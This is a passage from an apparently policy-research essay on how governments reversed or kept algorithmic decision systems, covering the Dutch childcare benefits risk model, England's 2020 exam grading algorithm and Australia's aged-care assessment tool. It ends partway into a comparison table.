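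The parliamentary committee reported on 17 December 2020 and blamed all three branches of the state. The cabinet replied on 15 January 2021 and decided to pay victims a flat sum quickly (Rijksoverheid, *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'*, 2021). By the time MPs debated the report on 19 January, the whole cabinet had resigned (Tweede Kamer, *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag*, 2021). The model had then been idle for fourteen months. It was also not the reason the cabinet resigned, since parliament had left risk profiles and blacklists out of the committee's remit.

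The algorithm became a public issue in its own right later in 2021. In October, Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) described it as discrimination through the unregulated use of algorithms. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a set of questions and answers on the study, called the model a small but important part of the scandal that had received too little attention. The MP Renske Leijten demanded that the government publish the system. In November the ministry responded with an explanation and more than seventy documents, but said it couldn't promise they were complete. On 25 November the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) fined the finance minister for the unlawful use of nationality.

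Van Nispen's inquiry published its report, "Blind voor mens en recht" (blind to people and the law), on 26 February 2024. According to the House of Representatives' English summary, *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision presents its findings*, the main conclusion was that all three branches of government had been blind to their own inhumane and unjust treatment of citizens. The inquiry's findings on the model were that it had no statistical correction for bias and that officials had confused the risk of an error with the risk of fraud.

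### SyRI was a different system

The Dutch court ruling that secondary accounts often describe as striking down the childcare algorithm was about a different system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie). SyRI belonged to the social affairs ministry and had its own legal basis. It linked personal data from several public bodies, such as work, benefits and tax records, to flag people for fraud investigation, usually in particular neighbourhoods. Civil-society groups sued, and on 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, mainly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The government did not appeal.

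No court ended the benefits office's model; its managers had already stopped using it. The 2024 inquiry report, published by the Tweede Kamer, examines the model and SyRI in separate case studies. The two are easy to confuse because of their dates and because the benefits office passed its risk scores to joint inspection projects with other agencies. But they provide quite different evidence on whether delegation can be undone. SyRI is the clearer example of a court taking away a government's power to use a system, whereas the benefits office gave up the childcare model when its staff were needed elsewhere and its paperwork was not in order.

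### Compensation in 2026

Recognised parents get at least €30,000, and those who lost more can claim more. By the deadline at the end of 2023, 68,376 parents had applied. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reported that the budget was heading towards €12 billion, while the Netherlands paid out €20.7 billion in all its benefits of this kind in 2024. Thousands of objections are still open. Sandra Palmen, the junior minister in charge, hopes to finish at the end of 2027, eight years after the model's last run.

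That date looks optimistic. One route to additional compensation runs through a foundation that Princess Laurentien set up. In September 2026 the foundation was closing about 300 cases a month, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026), and Palmen said it needed to close at least 675. In October the cabinet was still rewriting the compensation law. *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) describes a bill that clarifies which steps and deadlines apply to parents and municipalities.

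The compensation scheme has also paid people who may not have been victims. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). NRC's figure rests on anonymous sources. At €30,000 each, the payments would come to at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases slowed help for other parents. The ministry isn't asking for the money back, and it is hard to imagine a minister doing so after a scandal about reclaiming benefits from people who had done nothing wrong. The state had kept poor records of why it took the money, so it had to choose between paying too many people and making parents prove their innocence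 a second time.

Money cannot repair some of the harm. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reported that the tax authority had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from one mother over eight benefit years, some of it rightly. In 2017 it began taking money from her wages, leaving her €1,359 a month out of about €3,718 before tax. The deductions stopped only in 2022, more than a year after the cabinet had resigned over the affair. She said she had lost her home twice and that her €197,092 in compensation all went on debts. A court in The Hague also held the state liable to her three children, who had received €6,000 to €8,000 each, though it called the family an exceptional case.

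Authorities also took children of affected parents into care. *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), by the official committee on those children, the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, describes damaged relationships with their parents and fewer close ties with other people. The government had promised to reassess all the files, but in September 2026 EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that this would not happen for the time being.

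### Depth of the Dutch rollback

| Depth of rollback | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | Compensation from 2020, with completion planned for the end of 2027; no decision by December 2024 on redress for selection by the model itself | Extensive, but slow and unfinished |
| The tool | Last used in November 2019, shut down in July 2020, and barred from any use except research | Complete |
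| Automation of the task | Intensive checks halted in 2020 and restarted in phases from 2025 | Large, but temporary |
| Staff and skills | Officials had always made the final decisions | Little to undo |
| Legal authority | No more all-or-nothing rule, and a fine for using nationality, but no ban on risk selection | Partial |

The third row is the most interesting for the ratchet. If an office couldn't do without its selection software, we would expect trouble soon after it switched the software off. The benefits office went without this model and most of its intensive checks for about five years while still paying millions of households. It managed by checking less, not by hiring people to do the model's work. Checking less costs money, but nobody knows how much. According to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026), the government can't say how much it loses to fraud and error.

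The office didn't give up on automatic selection either. It began developing a successor in 2020, the year it shut the old model down, and by December 2024 it was running a second pilot of a selection model for rent benefit. Its stated reason was that there are too many applications for staff to read. This fits the net-growth claim better than anything in the Robodebt record, but the pressure comes from the size of the benefit system, since staff couldn't read every application before 2013 either.

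The cabinet also has a plan that would go deeper than anything in the five rows. It wants to pay childcare providers directly and abolish the childcare benefit, which would leave far fewer decisions about parents for officials or software to get wrong. The social affairs ministry worked on direct funding years before the scandal became public, but the government stopped the project.

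## The UK's 2020 exam grades: what the official record shows

Robodebt ran for more than four years and the Dutch risk model for more than six, but the UK government abandoned England's grading model four days after students received their results. Students in England take a broad set of exams, GCSEs, at 16 and A levels at 18, and university offers usually depend on A-level grades. In March 2020 the government cancelled both sets of exams because of the pandemic. It asked Ofqual, the exams regulator, to find another way of awarding grades and to keep the results close to those of earlier years.

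Ofqual asked schools for the grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject, and for a ranking of the students. By early June the exam boards held more than five million grades and rankings. The grades were generous, with 37.7% of A level entries at A or above, compared with 25.2% in 2019. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a "good day". Ofqual worried more about unfairness between schools, because students with cautious teachers would lose out to students with generous ones. There had been no time to train teachers to a common standard, so Ofqual standardised the grades with a statistical model.

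### How the model graded a class of 20

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out the calculation. For A levels it starts with the school's results in the subject over the previous three years, then adjusts them if this year's students did better or worse in their GCSEs than their predecessors. The share of the class due to receive grade $k$ or better is

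$$P_k = c_k + r\,(q_k - p_k)$$

Here $c_k$ is the share of the school's past students who got that grade or better. $p_k$ is the share who would have got it if they had done as well as students with similar GCSE results nationally, and $q_k$ is the same prediction for this year's class. The predictions come from sorting students nationally into ten bands by average GCSE result. In Ofqual's example subject, 78.6% of the top band had achieved an A or better, compared with 1.1% of the bottom band. $r$ is the share of students with traceable GCSE results, either this year or in the past, whichever is lower. Because the formula uses only the difference between $q_k$ and $p_k$, a school that usually beats the national pattern keeps its advantage.

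Take an invented history class of 20. In the past three years 20% of the school's history students got an A or better, when the national pattern predicted 18%. This year's class has stronger GCSEs, so the prediction rises to 30.5%, and 80% of the students have traceable results:

$$P_A = 20 + 0.8 \times (30.5 - 18) = 30\%$$

Six students can therefore get an A or better. Suppose the same calculation for the other grades allows one A*, the top grade, five As, five Bs, six Cs and three Ds. The model assigns these grades in the order of the teacher's ranking.

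| Place in the ranking | Teacher's grade | Model's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A* | A* |
| 2 | A* | A |
| 3–6 | A | A |
| 7–8 | A | B |
| 9–11 | B | B |
| 12–14 | B | C |
| 15–17 | C | C |
| 18–19 | C | D |
| 20 | D | D |

Eight of the 20 students drop a grade. Across England, the model lowered 39.1% of 718,276 A-level grades, or about 281,000, nearly always by a single grade. It raised 2.2%. Finally, the exam boards adjusted the cut-offs nationally so that each subject's grade totals came close to a national prediction. This could move a student near a boundary, such as the one ranked seventh, up or down.

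The teacher's grades made no difference to the history class's results, because the model used only her ranking of the students. A student's own GCSE results affected only the prediction for the class as a whole. If a school had a fail in most years, somebody at the bottom of the ranking was likely to fail, whatever the teacher expected. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) argues that it was reasonable to adjust teachers' grades to a school's history, but unfair to make individual grades follow that history in such detail.

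Ofqual tested the model on 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it predicted more than 90% of students' grades to within one grade, leaving out schools with fewer than ten students in the subject. Ofqual found this accuracy similar to that of ordinary exam marking, which is also inconsistent. But a student can lose a university place over an error of one grade. Ofqual also assumed in these tests that teachers had ranked their students correctly, and nobody knew how accurate the rankings were.

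### Who gained from the small-class rule

A school's past results are a poor guide to how a class of four will perform, so Ofqual relied more on teachers' grades when few students were entered. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the 2020 entry and past entries, an average that leans towards the smaller number. Below 5, students got their teachers' grades, and above 15 they got the statistical result. In between, Ofqual blended the two, with each counting for half at 10.

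Teachers' grades were generous, so students in small classes did better. In Latin, 72.4% of schools had classes small enough to be graded without the statistical model, and the share of students with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction. In mathematics, only 9.1% of schools had classes that small, and the share was 0.4 points above the prediction.

Fee-paying schools gained most, with their share of A grades or better rising by 4.7 percentage points on 2019, compared with 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges, which often teach large groups. Ofqual replied that results also diverge between types of school in an ordinary year, but the spread was wider in 2020. Between 2018 and 2019, the changes had ranged from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 0.8. Because fee-paying schools started from a much higher level, their share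 grew by about 11% in proportional terms, close to the 10% growth at comprehensives, while the colleges' share grew by less than 2%. The figures therefore only partly support the usual account that private schools gained at the expense of ordinary state schools.

Ofqual had foreseen this problem. It could have lowered grades in large classes to offset the generous grades in small ones, but that would have penalized students because other students had small classes. It chose instead to let national results rise slightly. This spared large classes from being marked down to compensate, but their students could still lose a university place to someone with a more generous grade, because the government had temporarily capped the number of places.

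### The reversal, day by day

Scotland's own exam body, the Scottish Qualifications Authority, adjusted teachers' estimates by its own method and issued results in the first week of August. On Friday 7 August students demonstrated in Glasgow, and on Tuesday 11 August the Scottish education secretary, John Swinney, withdrew every lowered grade. Swinney told the Scottish Parliament that the adjustments had lowered at least one grade for almost 76,000 students (*Deputy First Minister*, 2020). He noted that pass rates had risen fastest among students from deprived areas, even after the adjustments. But many young people felt that statistical modelling had determined their future, and he decided that their loss of faith in education mattered more than grade inflation.

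Times Higher Education's *Call for rest of UK to follow Scotland and scrap moderated grades* (2020) reported calls that day for the rest of the UK to do the same. Ofqual did not change its position. Its chair, Roger Taylor, had defended the method in a newspaper article on 9 August, *The fairest possible way to recognise students' achievements this year* (2020). On 12 August Gavin Williamson, England's education secretary, promised students an appeal based on their mock exams, and Ofqual's *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020) again called its approach the fairest available.

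Students in England received their A-level results on Thursday 13 August, and protests followed. On Monday 17 August Williamson and Ofqual dropped the model. The UK government's *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* (2020) cited "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes" and anomalies that Ofqual had not anticipated. Every student would get the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher. The same rule applied to GCSEs, whose results were due on Thursday 20 August.

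### Why it took only days

A-level students learned their grades on the same morning, in groups that already knew each other, and could compare them with what their teachers had expected. Teachers, parents and university admissions offices could complain with them. Robodebt's letters, by contrast, had reached people one at a time over years, and most recipients could not know that others had the same problem. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), which compares 40 campaigns, lists public awareness of the system and the visibility of criticism among the factors that affect how quickly an organisation drops an algorithm. Both were exceptionally high in the A-level case. Redden and Grant observe in *Learning from cancelled systems* that harm from such systems seldom sets off a debate on this scale.

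Critics could also see how the model worked. Ofqual consulted on its plans in April. It told schools in its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) that it would withhold the precise details until results day, and it then published them in full. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2020), which had spent a year investigating public-sector algorithms, called the process "in some ways pretty transparent" and thought the usual complaints about secrecy did not apply. The figures showing that fee-paying schools gained most came from Ofqual's own report.

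Timing limited the alternatives, because students whose university places depended on their grades needed answers within days. Human Services, by contrast, could correct welfare debts one at a time for more than two years. In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (2020), Taylor said that leaving schools to appeal against wrong grades had burdened teachers who were preparing for schools to reopen in two weeks.

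The government could act that fast because the exam boards had held the teachers' grades since June and could replace the results by sending those out. For large classes, the model needed only the teachers' rankings. If Ofqual had collected only the rankings for those classes, ministers would have had no other grades to issue on 17 August. They would have had to defend the model or ask schools for new grades during the summer holidays.

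The switch was also easy for the government. It had no debts to refund, and students kept whichever grade was higher, so no one's grade fell and hardly anyone had a reason to defend the model. The burden fell on universities and on students in other years.

The government chose the teachers' grades even though the model was more accurate in aggregate, with results much closer to the national pattern of earlier years. This is weak evidence against the threshold claim's prediction that governments will be slower to cancel accurate systems. Nobody can check which method was more accurate for individual students, because the exams never took place. Many of the protesters would probably also have objected to a more accurate model if it had still graded them on their school's past results.

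### What the reversal did not undo

The model continued to affect results after its withdrawal. About 2% of A-level entries, some 16,000, had received a higher grade from the model than from their teachers, and those grades stood. This treated the students decently, but it meant the government reversed only the unfavourable decisions.

A-level results did not return close to their 2019 level until 2023. In 2020, teachers' grades put the share of A-level entries at A or above roughly 12 percentage points higher than in 2019. In Scotland, the pass rate in Highers, the exams used for university entry there, rose by 14.4 percentage points. The government cancelled exams in England again in 2021 and had teachers award grades without a model, and results rose further. Exams returned in 2022 with lenient grade boundaries. Some schools had also graded more generously than others, an unfairness that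 Ofqual had built the model mainly to prevent. Students whose teachers had followed the instructions strictly had no remedy when others received optimistic grades.

Correcting university places was harder than reissuing certificates. Between 13 and 17 August, universities made decisions using the old grades, and some students accepted a second choice. The government said it would remove its cap on student numbers and told universities to honour every offer whose conditions students now met. But students had to contact the university themselves and withdraw from any other place they had accepted, and universities had only weeks to find room for them.

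Ofqual's figures cover England, so they leave out students outside the UK, who take A levels in more than 160 countries. Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) studied Bangladesh in *The Algorithmic Imprint*, their term for effects that last after an organisation stops using an algorithm. From July 2021 they interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers, nearly all of them twice, for about an hour each time. They had also held 103 informal conversations since September 2020 to win the trust of people who feared retribution. In the first round, participants described the exams and what had happened. In the second, the researchers asked them to reflect on whether the algorithm still affected them.

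Ehsan and colleagues conclude that the exam boards removed the calculation but kept the arrangements for supplying it with data. They find lasting effects on how schools produced data, on relations between people, and on students' mental well-being. One participant said of the algorithm that "its ghost" lived on in the revised grades. The prompts in the second round probably encouraged people to look for such effects, and 47 interviews can't show how many students received a wrong grade or lost a place. But the central point also holds in England, where teachers had produced their grades as input to a model that would correct them, and those uncorrected grades became final after 17 August. The government did not return to its earlier way of grading because that would have required exams.

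### Could the model have locked in?

Delegation to the grading model had probably not become hard to undo in 2020. The mechanisms that might make delegation stick need time, and this model was for a single summer. Examiners would not forget how to mark in a year. No ministry had counted on savings from the model, no other system depended on it, and Ofqual had written the rules for that summer only. Students who wanted to improve their grades could sit exams that autumn. The government always meant to bring exams back, so the reversal ended an emergency measure a little early. It is almost no evidence on whether a state could give up a system it had relied on for ten years.

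The model might still have become routine if students had accepted their grades, because ministers would have had a working method when they cancelled exams again in 2021. Instead, they had teachers decide the grades that year. A system that marked scripts every summer, as some now propose for AI, would be a better test of whether delegation can be undone, because it could replace the examiners.

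| Depth of rollback | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | Lowered grades replaced after four days, higher ones kept; university places only partly restored | Largely complete, and fast |
| The tool | Withdrawn on 17 August 2020, though its higher grades still counted, including for GCSEs | Nearly complete |
| Automation of the task | Teachers' grades in 2020 and 2021, then exams from 2022 | Complete for individual grades |
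| Staff and skills | Examiners missed two summers' marking, in 2020 and 2021 | Little to undo |
| Legal authority | Rules written for one summer, with no ban on a similar model | Lapsed, not repealed |

Some of the model's statistical methods were in use before 2020 and remain part of ordinary grading. Exam boards use students' earlier results to predict how many should reach each grade nationally, and these predictions guide the grade boundaries. In an ordinary year, however, senior examiners read a selection of scripts before they recommend a boundary, and each student's grade depends on a paper that the student sat.

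## What governments put in place after the reversals

England went back to exams once the pandemic allowed it, so its ministers never had to replace the grading model. But benefits offices in Australia and the Netherlands still needed a way to check payments to millions of people.

Australia replaced income averaging with better data but kept the automation. Since December 2020 the law has counted wages in the fortnight when the employer pays them. Services Australia fills in part of a recipient's income report from the figures that employers send to the tax office each payday, and the recipient confirms or corrects the report. This is re-delegation, because software is again using matched records to work out what someone is owed. But the agency now knows when the money arrived, so it doesn't need to average. Mistakes are also found while people still have their payslips.

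### What became of the Robodebt recommendations

In November 2023 the government accepted, in full or in principle, all 56 Royal Commission recommendations that its response addressed. They included the legal framework for automation (recommendation 17.1) and the auditing body (17.2). Under the framework, people affected by an automated decision would get a plain-language explanation and a clear way to seek review, and agencies would publish their business rules and algorithms so that outside experts could check them.

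Almost three years later the government had still not created the framework. In mid-2026 it gave the Attorney-General the job of developing one, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, tried to speed things up with her own bill. The bill, described in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, would make agencies disclose where they use automated decisions, require a human override for high-risk ones and give people a fast right to review. Private members' bills in Australia rarely become law without the government's support, so this one is mostly a way to pressure the government.

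In the meantime departments kept automating, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman eventually assessed the health department against the two recommendations. He found that it had complied with neither, as reported in EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The first finding is fair, because the department could have published its rules and explained its decisions. The second is a finding about the government, because a single department can't set up an auditor for all the others.

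### The aged-care algorithm

Older Australians who want subsidised help at home first have an interview with an assessor, who enters their answers about mobility, memory and other needs into the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then places the person in a funding level, and another sets their priority in the queue. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, so it is closer to Robodebt's arithmetic than to a model that learns from data.

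The eight funding levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An error of one level changes a person's funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. The same article says designers should set the levels by assessing a large number of people, recording what care each one needed, and checking whether the care they received produced good results. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a given set of answers should lead to.

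The tool also combines 11 separate questionnaires, each with its own error rate. Suppose, for illustration, that each one gives a wrong reading 5% of the time and that the errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is then

$$1 - 0.95^{11} \approx 0.43$$

Many of those errors would be too small to change the final level, and some would cancel out. But an assessor who has spent an hour in someone's home is well placed to notice errors that would change it.

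Since 1 November 2025 the assessor has been unable to override them. A Senate inquiry heard that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget (The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*). That budget came out in May 2024, six months after the same Labor government had accepted the Robodebt recommendations. Labor had promised the Royal Commission while in opposition.

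HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site, reports that officials had told assessors they could apply clinical judgement to the tool's results, then dropped this at launch without consultation. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the outcome a betrayal of what the group had intended. Officials were still working on how to describe the arrangement shortly before it began. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of emails released under freedom of information, includes a message headed "Dot points on override" that an official marked as highly important and sent 18 days before the launch.

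The department defends the ban by arguing that aged-care money is limited and a standard method shares it out consistently. The concern is reasonable, since England's teachers gave generous grades when nothing constrained them, and assessors who sit with worried families might do the same. If they moved one in ten of the roughly 390,000 people on home-care packages up by a single level, the cost would be about A$375 million a year at the average gap between levels. However, the government underspent its aged-care budget by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, according to an MP's figures in Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed a shortage of capacity among providers. More generous assessments might therefore have lengthened the queue for care instead of exhausting the budget, at least that year.

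### How often the tool gets it wrong

Nobody knows how often the algorithm assigns the wrong level. The Ombudsman didn't test whether the assigned levels were clinically correct or estimate how many people had received a wrong one. The available evidence is a record of complaints, which suggests a problem but doesn't show how common it is.

The Senate inquiry heard of 834 requests for internal review. *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, by the opposition MP David Batt, cites another Senate hearing for a higher figure of 989 in the first five months, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. The counts may differ because officials gave them on different dates or included different kinds of request, but on either count the monthly rate rose more than tenfold. The algorithm may not account for the whole rise, since the government introduced a new program with new funding levels and charges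 on the same day as the algorithm. If the department completes assessments at the 2024–25 rate of more than 200,000 a year, only about 1% of people asked for a review.

The outcomes of the reviews are more worrying. According to Aged Care Guide, the department upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. Officials therefore altered almost six in ten of the decisions they reviewed. The error rate across all assessments must be much lower, because people with strong grounds are more likely to request a review and persist with it. But many frail people won't request one, however wrong the result.

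The Ombudsman described a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs, but the algorithm gave her a wait of ten to eleven months, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that the providers' association, Ageing Australia, had collected over 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. Providers earn more when clients have higher funding, so they have an interest in finding such examples, though that doesn't make the examples false.

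The department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and the 200,000 assessments of 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that these involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Trials in which an assessor can correct the result also provide little evidence of what happens when nobody can.

### The fight to restore the override

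The response was much quicker than with Robodebt. By April 2026, less than six months after the launch, the Ombudsman was investigating. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported him in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), and 21 politicians from across the parties signed an open letter. On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The Greens had sponsored it with the opposition Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock. The bill would let assessors overturn a result that they believed understated someone's needs or priority. According to Aged Care Insite, they could only revise results upwards, which makes the power humane but also expensive.

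Labor voted against the bill, and Rae promised that the government would create its own mechanism (Egan 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The government's plan, which Ageing Australia welcomed, was much narrower than the bill. It would allow human intervention when an outcome was "clearly incorrect", but assessors would refer such cases to the department and still couldn't change the result themselves. The Senate's bill had not passed the lower house, where Labor has a majority.

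The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October 2026. His office's favourable report in 2017 had helped ministers defend Robodebt, but this one was critical. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that it "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework" (Orange City Life). He also found that the department had not made sure that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, as UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reported from the Guardian. That finding complicates the case for an override a little, because an override depends on the competence of the person using it.

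One of Anderson's ten recommendations was a law allowing assessors to substitute their own decision when the outcome is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department "noted" this, which doesn't commit it to act, and pointed to its own narrower process. It had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, three weeks before the report. Anderson welcomed the publication but couldn't yet tell whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a result.

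The government expects to open its review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, fourteen months after it removed the override. It has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027. The Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* (2025) inquiry was due to finish in November 2026 but produced an interim report that month instead. The report made 19 recommendations, including changing the law so that a human can intervene at the point of assessment. The committee then extended the inquiry to November 2027, and Labor senators said they would wait for the final report before commenting.

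Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, accused the government of ignoring the lessons of Robodebt. She had been social services minister when Robodebt ended in 2019. Both major parties have therefore run automated systems in government and condemned them in opposition, which suggests that holding office creates the incentive to delegate.

The ratchet mechanism in aged care is the law. Assessors still visit people and record their needs, and in December 2024 the department awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts to the organisations that employ them, so restoring their authority would require hardly any new staff. But the rules under the new Aged Care Act prescribe the algorithm and give assessors no power to replace its decisions. Amato could defeat her Robodebt debt because Parliament had never authorised averaging. Someone with a low home-care level cannot make that argument,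 and must either win on the details of their own case or wait for Parliament to act. The government removed the override during ordinary budget preparations, but a Senate majority, an Ombudsman and a year of complaints have not restored it.

This is the best evidence in any of these cases that a delegated decision can be hard to take back even when the government still employs everyone needed to make it by hand. It doesn't show that delegation is permanent, because a government with a majority could restore the override in a week, and it has already retreated twice.

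### When the law changes but the software doesn't

A legal power to override an automated system doesn't guarantee that officials can use it. Australia's job seekers must complete set activities to keep their payments, and a largely automated system called the Targeted Compliance Framework penalises those who don't. In 2022 Parliament gave officials discretion over whether to cut off a payment. Nobody updated the system to include that decision, so it kept cancelling payments unlawfully for over two years (iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*).

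The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) made seven recommendations, which the responsible agencies accepted. The Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF) was in place before Robodebt ended, so it isn't a successor. Parliament had done what aged-care campaigners are now asking for, but recipients didn't benefit until someone changed the program. The Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?*, on an investigation about a man's protection visa, urged every agency to be prepared to check an automated output when there is a serious question about it.

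Disability insurance is the next large field for automated decisions. A 2026 bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for people with disabilities, would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations". The government's explanatory memorandum defines these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. The last phrase reflects how Australian law describes decisions. Statutes often require an official to be "satisfied" that, for example, an impairment is permanent, and in 2018 the Federal Court held in a tax case that a decision ordinarily involves a mental process. A department that wants software to decide such questions therefore needs Parliament to treat the output as if it came from a person's mental process.

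Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill would automate decisions that ordinarily depend on human judgement and make them harder to review. Supporters mainly cite cost, because the scheme has grown far beyond what its founders planned. A Senate committee's interim report recommended passing the bill with a reform roadmap and further clarifications, but Ability News describes the report as four different political readings of the same evidence.

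The disability bill would extend automation to decisions that everybody agrees require judgement, whereas Robodebt automated a calculation that officials had wrongly treated as mechanical. The bill would also provide the legal authority that Robodebt lacked. A government could conclude from Robodebt that it should automate less, or that it should get Parliament's permission first. Australia has mostly drawn the second conclusion in aged care and disability insurance.

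### The Netherlands: new powers, some restraint

The court that ruled against SyRI in February 2020 objected to the rules for linking data but did not require the Dutch government to stop linking data altogether. The government responded within months by sending parliament a bill that gave certain partnerships of public bodies a legal basis for sharing and analysing personal data. Parliament passed it in 2024, and it took effect in 2025. Critics called it "Super SyRI", which is a little misleading because the law covers named partnerships dealing with matters such as organised crime, money laundering and complex care cases. It also contains safeguards that SyRI lacked.

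Another selection system survived both reversals. From 2012 the student-finance agency, DUO, used an algorithm to decide which students to check for falsely claiming the higher grant for living away from home. It assigned risk according to age, type of education and the distance between the student's and parents' addresses. Journalists reported in 2023 that the students accused of fraud overwhelmingly had a migration background, and the education minister stopped the algorithm. It had run for three years after the tax authority shut down its own risk model over similar concerns, and neither the fall of the cabinet nor a parliamentary inquiry had led anyone to switch it off. The government later apologised and set aside €61 million for about 10,000 students.

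Amsterdam is the clearest case of a public body that chose not to delegate. The city developed a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved closer investigation, and did most of what critics of the childcare model had asked for. The developers left out nationality, chose a method whose reasoning people could inspect, tested for bias and consulted welfare recipients, who largely opposed the project. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background too often, so the developers reweighted the training data. In a live pilot in 2023, it instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The model also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city abandoned it.

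Smart Check never became routine, so ending it was easy. Caseworkers had kept doing the work during the pilot, and no budget depended on the model. The city also had a comparison between the model and its staff, which the national benefits office never had for the childcare model. But Amsterdam returned to a human process that may have its own biases, and it did not rule out using a better model. Meanwhile, the benefits office kept piloting its new selection model for rent benefit.

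### The United Kingdom: exams and benefits

Restraint has lasted longest in England. No government has tried to assign students' grades from their school's past results since August 2020. The current question is whether AI should mark exam scripts. Ofqual stated in 2024 that exam boards may not use AI as the sole marker of a student's work, because its rules require human judgement. Boards may use AI to support or check human markers.

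The protests of 2020 may not explain this rule. Ofqual's reasons concerned accuracy, bias and transparency, and a regulator might have reached the same position without having built a grading model. The rule is also easier to reverse than it looks, because Ofqual writes its own conditions for exam boards and can amend them after a consultation, without a vote in Parliament. If AI marking became clearly more consistent than human marking, exam boards would have good reasons to ask for a change.

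In benefits, by contrast, the Department for Work and Pensions began using machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Officials make the final decision. An internal assessment released in late 2024 found that the model selected people unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department kept using it, arguing that a human always checks the case, although Dutch reviewers had also checked cases, to little effect.

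In 2025 Parliament relaxed the general restriction on decisions made solely by automated means, giving public bodies more room to automate. It kept stricter limits on decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about a solely automated decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. These safeguards apply after the decision is made, like the appeal after results day that ministers first offered in 2020 to students whose grades came from a model.

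### Two American cases

In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' discretion over home-care hours with an algorithm that sorted disabled and elderly people into categories, each with a fixed number of hours. Some people lost many hours of weekly help although their condition had not improved. In 2018 a state court barred the algorithm because the state had adopted it without proper public notice. By 2019 the state had followed the required procedure and adopted a replacement, in which a standardised assessment sorts people into tiers and nurses allot hours using set times for each task. This gives nurses somewhat more discretion than the algorithm did, but much less than they had before 2016.

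In April 2020 the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, software that predicted where property crime would occur. Activists had campaigned against it for years, but the chief of police cited its cost during the pandemic. The department had already ended a separate program that ranked people by their supposed risk of offending. In the same year it adopted what it called data-informed policing, in which commanders use crime data to choose where to send patrols. Removing the vendor's predictions restored some human choice, but the department still sent officers to places with many recorded crimes.

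### The successors compared

| System ended | Successor | Override | New legal limit | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
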